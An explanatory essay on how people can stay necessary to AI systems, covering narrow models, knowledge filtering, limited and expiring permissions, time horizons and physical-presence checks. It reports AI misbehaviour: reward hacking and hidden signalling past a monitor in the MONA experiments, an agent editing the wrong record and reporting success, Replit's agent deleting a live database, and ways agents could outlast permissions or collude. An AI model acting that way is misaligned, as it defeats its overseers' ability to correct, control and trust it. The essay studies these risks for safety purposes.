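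In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) accept that much human participation in AI systems will not last. People now catch AI's errors and supply abilities it lacks. For example, a food company might let an AI system propose recipes and have people taste them, but a machine may one day do the tasting or make it unnecessary. Other participation persists only because people value it. A student works through a proof to learn from it, and a doctor signs off a treatment because she is responsible for it. This kind of participation can last as long as people care about learning and responsibility.

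Fourati and colleagues' main argument is about tasks whose goal doesn't exist until somebody has worked on them. A user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and decides that she wants a warm neighbourhood café. She formed this wish by comparing the pictures, so it wasn't there for a cleverer system to detect at the start. They argue that if a system predicted all this and produced the café picture immediately, she might well reject it, because she wouldn't have made the comparisons that would have led her to like it.

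The argument is a good one for this customer and her picture, but it doesn't show that the task would stop if she refused. The system could finish a picture anyway, and the company could sell it to somebody else. Her part may also shrink to choosing between two drafts. The paper also excludes tasks whose goal is clear from the start, such as sorting records or converting units. Paying invoices and running a power station are much closer to those tasks than to designing a café, so the argument gives the least protection where an AI system acting alone could do the most harm.

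Li and colleagues start from what a system can learn about its own work. A reference in a paper's bibliography can look complete but point to an article that doesn't exist. A checker that reads only the paper sees the same text whether or not the article exists, so however intelligent it is, it has to look outside the paper to find out. By the same reasoning, if two runs of an AI system leave identical records and only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the records cannot tell which.

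This shows that the information has to come from outside the system, but a library catalogue could provide it, and Li and colleagues agree that machines can carry out most checks. They reserve for people the authority to set and change the system's goals. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that the airline would accept a claim for a discounted fare after the trip.

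Both papers establish that people are necessary for AI to count as serving them. Fourati and colleagues show that in some tasks only the person concerned can judge whether the result is right. Li and colleagues show that a system which serves human purposes must take its goals from some person or institution. Their claim is limited to such systems by definition, so a system that stopped taking its goals from people would fall outside it and could keep working. Neither paper shows that anyone could stop it by refusing to cooperate. One person is also enough to meet Li and colleagues' condition. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were all AI systems would meet it if he set their goals himself.

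## Systems limited to a narrow scope

An app that only translates menus can't replace a ruler's soldiers and officials. If every AI system were that narrow, people would still have to do the rest of the work, or at least carry results from one system to the next. But the leading models are general, so a system will usually stay narrow only if somebody limits its scope.

### Three ways to narrow a system

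Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about ordinary medicines but can't help anyone make a poison. The developer could narrow the assistant's knowledge by leaving texts about poisons out of its training data. A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It can't recall facts that were missing from that text, although it may infer some of them.

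The developer could instead narrow what the assistant learns by training it on a single task. AlphaGo, for example, only plays the board game Go. A method that takes less computation is to *distil* a small model from a large one, which means training it to copy the large model's answers in one field.

The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and restrict its tools and permissions, as the firm did by never connecting its invoice agent to the bank.

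The three limits differ in what it takes to undo them, and much depends on who is trying.

| What is narrow | How the developer could undo it | How someone with only a copy of the model could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Switch to a version that learned from all the data, or train this one on the missing texts | Collect the missing texts and train the model on them, or paste them into the question |
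| Task | Train the model on other tasks, or use a general model instead | The same, with less data and computing power |
| Access | Change a setting | Connect the model to other tools |

Leaving knowledge out of a system restricts customers and thieves more than the developer, who may keep a complete version on another server. A single-task system such as AlphaGo can be almost impossible to broaden, but this matters less than it seems because someone who wants a system for pharmacy work can rent a general model the same day.

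### Proposals for keeping AI narrow

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known early case for separate systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that researchers usually pictured very advanced AI as one mind pursuing a goal, and suggested thinking of AI as a set of services, each of which performs a task such as translating a document or testing a circuit. Research and development also consists of tasks, so automating them would produce new services faster, until the services covered nearly everything. Agents would be one kind of service among many. According to *Comprehensive AI Services*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drexler did not consider them "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

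The industry has since gone a different way. Companies do sell AI as many separate products, but most of them run on a few large general models, so they are often separate only in how they are sold. Drexler also never promised that people would remain necessary. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said that "comprehensive" played the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". In the abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expects "potentially thorough automation of human tasks".

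Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, wants to forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He sets out this proposal in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, and would allow most other systems. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties would be legal but would need careful management.

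Autonomy is the weak point in this scheme. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training such systems to plan badly, or to avoid questions about what to do. The second option would be a behavioural restraint, so it would be only as reliable as the training.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has the most developed proposal for a powerful system that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning actions open to it, and that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. For example, if asked how likely a hospital's records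 system is to fail if the hospital installs a software update tonight, it might answer 4 per cent.

Two features of the training are supposed to keep the system from developing goals. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the system treats human ambitions as facts to explain, not as examples to copy. The training would also never reward an answer for its effects after someone used it, so it would give the system no incentive to learn to manipulate people.

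In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a formal version of the argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the paper's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. For instance, the paper lists what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it.

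Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the intended arrangement, in which ordinary software around the predictor receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing the update. The predictor estimates the harm, and the software drops the action if the risk is too high. This could be a very good safeguard, but somebody could leave out the risk check, repeatedly ask the predictor what a skilled agent would do next, and have a program carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and the 2026 paper states that its guarantees don't rule it out, so the design limits the predictor but not necessarily what a system built around it can do.

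### Leaving knowledge out

Researchers have tested withholding knowledge from models much more thoroughly than these larger schemes. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They first kept every document that contained fewer than two words from a list that included "pathogen", which was more than 90 per cent of documents. The researchers then used a small language model to select which of the others to drop. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped this second step and dropped every document with two or more listed words, about 8 per cent of the total.

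The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about weapons-related biology, and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have usually failed within a few hundred.

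The filtered models were much easier to defeat by supplying text than by extra training. They answered questions well when given the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences survived both extra training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. That is true for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the task is to combine 50 papers.

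Filtering whole documents is also crude. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that an early language model picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Instead of filtering out whole documents, they removed individual tokens about medicine. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, because the leading models are far larger than any tested here.

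Another approach lets the model learn the material but confines it to parameters that can be removed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's parameters for biology, allowed texts labelled as biology to change only those, and set those parameters to zero after training. The method needed about 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability. It is less affected by mislabelled texts than filtering is, because knowledge from unlabelled biology texts also tends to end up in the reserved parameters.

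*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps abilities such as virology in modules its owner can switch on and off. A virology laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, and the public could use it with the module off. In a test of five such combinations, one modular model came close to matching five separately filtered models at a fifth of the training cost. This is useful for a company that wants to serve both groups, but it is a weak promise to outsiders because the owner can switch the module back on.

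Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, adjusted the model at every fiftieth training step to make it worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text would bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Experiment | Parameters | Missing subject | Method | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Filtering | Still resisting at 305 million |
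| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | "Unlearning" after training | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Reserved parameters, then deletion | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Filtering | 0.1 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Filtering and suppression | 2.1 million |

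The results for filtering differ by a factor of more than 3,000, mostly, it seems, because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had learned from general web pages, so a little direct practice on papers was probably enough for the filtered model to match it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, which is harder. Comparisons within each experiment are still informative, and they show that removing knowledge during training lasts longer than removing it afterwards. But nobody yet knows how long it would take to restore missing knowledge in a leading model.

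Filtering also suits some purposes much better than others. It suits dangerous virology because the subject has its own vocabulary and few legitimate users. But an invoice agent needs to know about invoices to be useful, so filtering out knowledge won't keep a bookkeeper necessary.

### Limiting what an agent may do

For ordinary work, limits on access are more practical. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested an agent in a program for managing a company's clients. The agent could act only through *typed actions*, requests in a fixed format that software checks before carrying them out. If a user lacked permission to delete clients, the software did not offer the agent a "delete" action. If a request lacked a phone number, the software reported the missing field to the agent. If a request matched several clients or involved several steps, a person had to choose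 or confirm.

With these limits, the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With three of the safeguards switched off, it completed 17 and made two harmful changes. In one test, the user asked the agent to update John's phone number when three clients were called John. The limited agent asked which John the user meant, while the agent without the three safeguards changed the wrong client's record and reported success.

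With the limits, each action took about 6 seconds instead of 4.5, but the agent got more done. This contradicts the common assumption that limits always make a system less useful. But the study was very small. Sohail and Haider tried each task once, in one application, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that was old by 2026. They also built the system they tested, and chose many of the tasks to provoke the errors it was meant to catch. A better model might have asked about the three Johns without any safeguard.

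It also isn't clear that the typed actions caused the improvement. A person stepped in on eight of the 25 tasks when the safeguards were on, and on none when they were off. Seven of the unlimited agent's eight failures involved ambiguous names or several steps, where the limited version was designed to ask for help. Neither harmful change exceeded the user's permissions, since the user was allowed to edit every client. So the study is better evidence for asking a person at the right moment than for narrow permissions alone.

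### Joining narrow systems together

The main objection to narrow systems is that people can combine them, just as weapons that look harmless individually can add up to an invasion force. Extending this lesson from armies to AI is an inference, and it probably understates the problem, because a short script is often enough to pass results between two programs, and an AI agent can write it.

Some of the evidence already described fits this objection. A model without biology knowledge becomes useful again when someone connects it to a library, and a predictor without goals becomes an agent when someone puts it in a loop. Aguirre even proposes joining limited components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, with people supervising it. Narrow components don't provide that supervision, so it has to be required separately.

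Inspecting each component doesn't help much either, because the possible combinations multiply with every tool added, as McCann notes. An agent with three tools that each accept ten instructions has 30 possible actions at each step and about 24 million possible five-step sequences. With six such tools, it has about 778 million possible sequences.

To see how people can drop out, consider how the pharmacy chain might restock its vaccines with three narrow services:

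1. A forecasting service reads the stock levels and appointments, and recommends a number of doses.
2. An ordering service turns that number into an order with an approved wholesaler.
3. A payment service pays any invoice that matches an order.

At first a pharmacist types the recommended number into the ordering service, and a bookkeeper forwards the invoice. Then somebody writes a script that does both. The chain can now buy vaccines without anyone taking part, although no service has gained any new ability. Suppose a clinic enters 40 appointments as 4,000. Every service then works as designed. The forecasting service recommends 4,000 doses, the ordering service fills in the form, and the payment service pays because the invoice matches the order.

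The chain could put a person back in several places. A pharmacist who checked the forecast before the order was placed would probably notice the 4,000, but the chain could remove her as easily as it did before. A bookkeeper who had to approve the payment could withhold it, but by then the wholesaler would have delivered the vaccines and the chain would owe for them. To prevent a wrong order, a person has to approve it just before it becomes binding.

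The approval rule also has to cover every way of ordering. If the website requires a pharmacist's approval but the wholesaler accepts orders by email, the script can avoid the approval by sending an email. The wholesaler is therefore best placed to enforce the rule, by refusing any order not signed with a key that a pharmacist holds and the software can't use. The company couldn't then remove the approval step on its own. One pharmacist could still stand in for another, so pharmacists would be indispensable only as a group, and they would still have to read what they sign.

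The objection has limits, because combining systems can't supply a capability that none of them has. A chess program, a translator and a payment service together still lack a virologist's knowledge. Narrowness can therefore work like the "missing link" in an army, as long as the missing capability is rare. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous might be rare enough if developers kept it out of every widely available model, but the ability to fill in forms is too common.

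The systems may even become connected without anyone deliberately joining them. Bengio and his co-authors warned in 2025 that narrow agents could collude, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limited systems can become hard to control when there are enough of them. Removing the script would solve the problem in the pharmacy example, but the connection would be much harder to find if hundreds of services from different companies were already exchanging orders.

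### Whether anyone would choose narrow systems

Many customers would rather have a system that acts than one that only makes recommendations, because a service that recommends ordering 40 doses still leaves the pharmacist with work to do. The users who switched their coding agents to automatic approval made much the same choice.

The usual reply is that narrow systems can be cheaper and more reliable. There is good evidence for this in some sciences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a protein model with only 111 million parameters that outperformed the previous leading methods. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the general model GPT-4. He adds that companies already distil small, specialised models from large ones because the small ones cost less to run.

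Proteins may be an unusually favourable case, since the task is well defined and researchers can check the answers. Driving safely requires a broad understanding of the world, as Aguirre points out, even though it sounds like a narrow task. An AI pharmacy assistant also needs broad knowledge. A customer who asks whether she can take a tablet before a long flight is asking about medicine, sleep, alcohol and time zones at once, and a system limited to the package leaflet will often give her an inadequate answer.

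Where narrow systems are cheaper, the saving comes from using a small model, which can run without a person just as a large one can. The three vaccine services might cost very little, and the script that joins them would also save two people's time. The pharmacist's signature adds an expense that the company will be tempted to avoid if its competitors don't pay for one.

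## Systems limited to short stretches of action

The pharmacy chain could leave its three vaccine services as they are but give them a short action horizon, which limits how long they may run before a pharmacist renews their permission. Such a limit suits an owner who needs a general system, because it doesn't depend on what the system knows or which tools it has.

Researchers also use "horizon" for two other things. A *time horizon* is the length of task that a system can complete, and an *optimisation horizon* is how far ahead its training rewards it for planning. A system could be rewarded in training for planning very far ahead, and be able to complete week-long tasks, but still have to stop every ten minutes when its permission to act expires.

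### How long a task AI can complete

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

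A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups tasks by how long they would take a person, and reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

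The 50 per cent horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. According to Cotra, it was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, in early 2026. She reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

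The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) attributed this partly to having only about 230 tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the calculation treated the human timings, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

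METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Agents do less well on work that researchers delegate to them. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary widely by type of work, and the agents fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

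Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's chart. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Task length can't explain all of the gap. If failures built up steadily with length, a system that succeeded 80 per cent of the time at 12 minutes would succeed about 4 per cent of the time at three hours, and OpenAI's agents do far better than that. Many of the failures probably come from unclear or impossible requests, which an agent would fail at any length.

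### How far ahead training rewards planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards for its actions, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Each step usually gets credit for its own reward and all later rewards. This teaches the agent to plan ahead, which can include setting up ways to cheat.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to one point for correct tests, and up to one more for the share of those tests that its program passes. The set-up comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), but the rewards in this table are invented.

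| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing these tests: ordinary training | Credit for writing these tests: MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training encourages an agent to write easy tests because they raise its reward at the next step. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, does not credit an action with later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

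An agent that learned only from immediate rewards might never do anything useful for later, so MONA adds an overseer:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, estimates how much that step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out.
3. Training rewards the step for this approval and for any immediate reward, and passes nothing back from later steps.

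If *r* is the immediate reward, *a* the overseer's approval and *T* the last step, the credit for step *i* (ignoring the usual discount for distant rewards) is

ordinary training: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The model scored lower during training with MONA than with ordinary training, but its programs did better on thorough tests written by others.

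In a second experiment, the model assessed loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

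In the third experiment, a simple grid game, an agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long optimisation horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks in to score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one block.

The method depends on the overseer judging plans in advance. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and based approval on the result. The model again hinted at nationality in its summaries, because those hints led to better-scoring decisions.

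MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could usually detect and correct. The evidence for MONA is limited, since both experiments with language models had only two steps. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just stores the expected answer to each test.

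MONA does not limit the action horizon. A model trained this way could run for a month without anyone's permission. The overseer who approved its steps in training need not be present during that month, or be human. MONA is a behavioural restraint, and Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it removes an incentive to cheat over several steps. But their advice on step size is useful for setting an action horizon. Each step should be short enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it.

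### Permissions that run out

An expiring permission stops working at a set time, whatever the agent using it intends. Amazon's cloud service, for example, issues temporary credentials that by default last an hour, and rejects them after that. But programs usually fetch new ones automatically, because the expiry is meant to make stolen credentials useless. Expiry creates an action horizon only if renewal requires something that only a person has, such as a physical security key, and the service that accepts the credential enforces the expiry.

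An agent that must hand back control also has to leave its work in a state that a person can take over. If it loses access halfway through moving a database, records may be missing from both the old copy and the new one. The agent therefore needs enough warning before the cutoff to finish or undo what it has started.

Even a well-enforced time limit can let an agent do a lot. A fast agent may do half a day's human work in an hour, so a limit on the number of actions may be more meaningful than one on time. An agent can also schedule a script to run after its permission expires, unless the expiry cancels everything the agent started.

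The limit also has to cover all of an owner's agents together. By August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because people or agents could solve them all at the same time. So an owner with 1,000 agents could finish such work in an hour without renewing any permissions.

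Checks at fixed intervals can also miss the moments when they matter most. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Li and colleagues cite this incident in arguing for checks before irreversible actions as well as at intervals. With only an hourly limit, the agent could have deleted the database in the first minute, before any check.

An agent whose permission expires depends on its owner somewhat as an army depends on its supply depots. This comparison is an inference, and it fails if a script can renew the permission every hour for years.

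### Forty one-hour runs

Some work can't be split among agents working in parallel, because each part depends on the one before. METR's example is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. An owner can still divide such work into a sequence of short runs.

Suppose a museum wants an AI agent to move its catalogue to a new database, a job that would take a programmer 40 hours. The museum limits each of the agent's runs to work that would take the programmer an hour. At the end of a run, the agent writes down what it has done, what it tried without success and what comes next. A script then starts a new run, in which the agent reads the notes and carries on. Coding agents already do something similar when they continue from a summary of a conversation that has become too long for them.

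A 40-hour project split into 40 one-hour runs succeeds with probability *p*⁴⁰ if each run succeeds with probability *p* given that the earlier ones did, and no later run repairs an earlier failure. If each run is 99 per cent reliable, the project succeeds about 67 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. So once the runs are reliable enough, a one-hour limit hardly prevents a 40-hour project, and it matters only if a person has to act between runs.

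The table shows how much a review after each run would help, assuming the reviewer can fix any failure she notices and never spoils good work.

| Reliability of each run | Whole project, no review | Reviewer catches 40% of failures | Reviewer catches 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 30% | 82% |
| 99% | 67% | 79% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found about forty per cent of the hidden defects in an agent's code.

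Nobody has measured directly whether agents succeed 99 per cent of the time on hour-long tasks. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, and the results would be very sensitive to a few broken ones. But its 50 per cent horizons allow a rough estimate. If failures occur at a constant rate, a 12-hour horizon means that Opus 4.6 had about a 94 per cent chance of getting through each hour of work, and would finish the museum's project about 10 per cent of the time. The horizon's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours puts the chance of finishing the project anywhere from 0.5 to 66 per cent.

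The assumption of a constant rate is crude but not absurd. Li and colleagues cite METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, as about 55 minutes at 50 per cent success and 20 minutes at 80 per cent. If the rate were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be 18 minutes.

On the same assumption, a success rate of 99 per cent an hour corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of 69 hours, and 99.9 per cent to one of 693 hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in early 2026, the best models would reach 69 hours around the end of 2026 and 693 hours in early 2028. These projections are for tidy software tasks. In messier work like OpenAI's research, agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so a long chain of tasks with nobody watching would usually go wrong somewhere.

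Actual chains could do better or worse than the formula predicts. A later run may correct an earlier mistake, which the formula ignores. Mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened in models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, which did reason first, stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn.

Cutting the work into smaller pieces may not help the agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. If that is also true of pieces of a larger project, an agent would be more likely to fail somewhere in ten three-minute runs than in one half-hour run. A limit of a few minutes would then restrict an agent more than a one-hour limit does, even if no person had to step in between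 runs.

### What the reviews cost

If the museum's programmer spends six minutes on each of 40 reviews, she spends four hours in total. The project would have taken her 40 hours, so the museum saves 90 per cent of her time, leaving aside the cost of running the agent. The saving falls to 75 per cent at 15 minutes a review, 50 per cent at 30 minutes, and zero at an hour.

The loss of speed is more serious. Suppose the agent works four times as fast as she does. Without reviews it would finish in ten hours, so the museum could start it in the evening and have a new catalogue by morning. With reviews, the agent stops 15 minutes after she goes home. If she takes half an hour on average to notice that a run has finished, the project needs ten hours of running, four of reviewing and 20 of waiting. That comes to 34 working hours, hardly faster than doing it by hand. An owner who mainly wants to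 save labour might accept this delay, but it rules out having results by morning.

The museum could review less often. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the longest stretch that is still likely enough to be free of errors. If *τ* is the lowest acceptable probability that a whole stretch is correct, the number of runs between checks is

*L* = ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

With runs that are 95 per cent reliable and a target of 50 per cent, that gives 13 runs. With 99 per cent reliability and a stricter target of 90 per cent, it gives ten. The programmer would then spend the same four hours reviewing, split into four one-hour reviews, while the agent would wait only two hours for her instead of 20, and the project would take 16 hours. But a bad decision could affect up to ten runs before she saw it.

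It is harder to say whether she could judge the work. Six minutes is little time to check work that would have taken her an hour, and the programmers who found hidden defects spent nearly 11 minutes on much smaller tasks. Some mistakes also look fine at every boundary. In the third run, the agent might decide that a blank date in the old catalogue means "unknown", when the museum's staff had used it to mean "same as the object above". The new records would look tidy, and she might approve 30 more runs before a curator noticed that hundreds of Roman coins had lost their dates. A longer review of more work would give her a better chance of seeing the effects of that decision.

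Deliberate cheating is even harder to catch in short reviews. In the MONA experiments, the easy tests were all correct, so a reviewer who looked only at that step could reasonably have approved them. Reviewers would still have to catch the agent's mistakes, but training like MONA's would make short reviews more useful because it removes the agent's incentive to prepare something in one run that helps it in a later one.

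For now, reviews may add little work for some owners, because people step in anyway. OpenAI's researchers intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so one or two compulsory stops would often have come when somebody was already helping. That will change as the agents improve. At 99.9 per cent reliability, a programmer who reviewed one 40-run project a week would have about two failures to find among some 2,000 reviews a year. It would be hard to justify her four hours a week by the errors she caught. The remaining reason to keep her would be that she could refuse to renew the permission. Her refusal would stop the work only if nobody else at the museum could renew the permission or raise the limit from one hour to 40.

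## Actions that require a person to be physically present

A script can renew the museum agent's permission every hour if renewal takes only a password or a click. If renewal required someone to walk to the server room and turn a key, neither a script nor an intruder controlling the programmer's computer from another country could do it.

Nobody can copy a person the way a script copies a password, and other people can see whether she is there. She can also be in only one place at a time, which limits how many actions can happen at once. If a gas valve turns only by hand and each visit takes 20 minutes, an engineer can close 24 valves in an eight-hour day, and 100 engineers can close 2,400. An AI agent that wrongly decided that 50,000 buildings had leaks would need all 100 engineers for 21 working days to close the valves, and somebody would surely notice the mistake in that time. With motorised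 valves and a password, the agent could cut off the whole city in minutes. If the leaks were real, however, the delay from closing valves by hand would be disastrous.

### Two people and a code

Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found a German aircraft on a runway, loaded with American nuclear weapons and with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane began to take off without permission. One of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead. The sentry was present, alert and aware of the stakes, but he had no reliable way to stop an unauthorized takeoff.

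The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Missile crews also need a launch code sent from outside, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. But a code is only information, so entering it proves only that someone had it, and it protects nothing once too many people know it. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that until 1977 crews had to set an unlocking panel to eight zeros before they could fire Minuteman missiles, and that every crew knew this. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman missile.

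The two-person rule relies on people instead. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified as reliable, assigned to the task, and knowledgeable enough to spot a wrong act promptly, and both must step in at once to stop one. Leaving someone alone with the opportunity to tamper breaks the rule even if that person touches nothing. The rule establishes that two particular, qualified people are there, which is more than most presence requirements prove, but it can't prove that they are paying attention or that they aren't colluding.

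The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the crew in a missile launch centre must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Either officer can therefore stop their own crew from launching, but not the other crews. Turning the keys sends only one "launch vote", and two votes are enough to launch. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, so two crews could launch the missiles even if the other three refused.

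The officers also check only that an order is genuine. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, in training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposed that the military command centre should send an order to the crews only after two other officials had confirmed it. It seems better to add a second person at that stage, because officials who take part in the decision can ask about its purpose.

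### Touching a key and holding down a pedal

A security key is a small device, usually for a USB port, that stores a secret number and never reveals it. When its owner logs in to a website, the site sends a random challenge, which the key signs with the secret only after someone touches a metal contact. A thief abroad may steal the owner's password but can't touch the key. The touch shows only that something like a finger was there, and at least one programmer has built a motorised finger to press his own key. Some keys also require a fingerprint, which ties the touch to a particular person, or a PIN, which anyone who knows it can enter.

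A person's physical presence doesn't show that they understood the request. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, where several people had to sign large transfers with hardware devices. The signers were all real and authorised, but the thieves had altered the web page on which they reviewed the transfer to make it look routine, and the signers did not catch the difference on their own devices. A safer device would explain in plain words what the signature will do, on a screen that the connected computer can't change.

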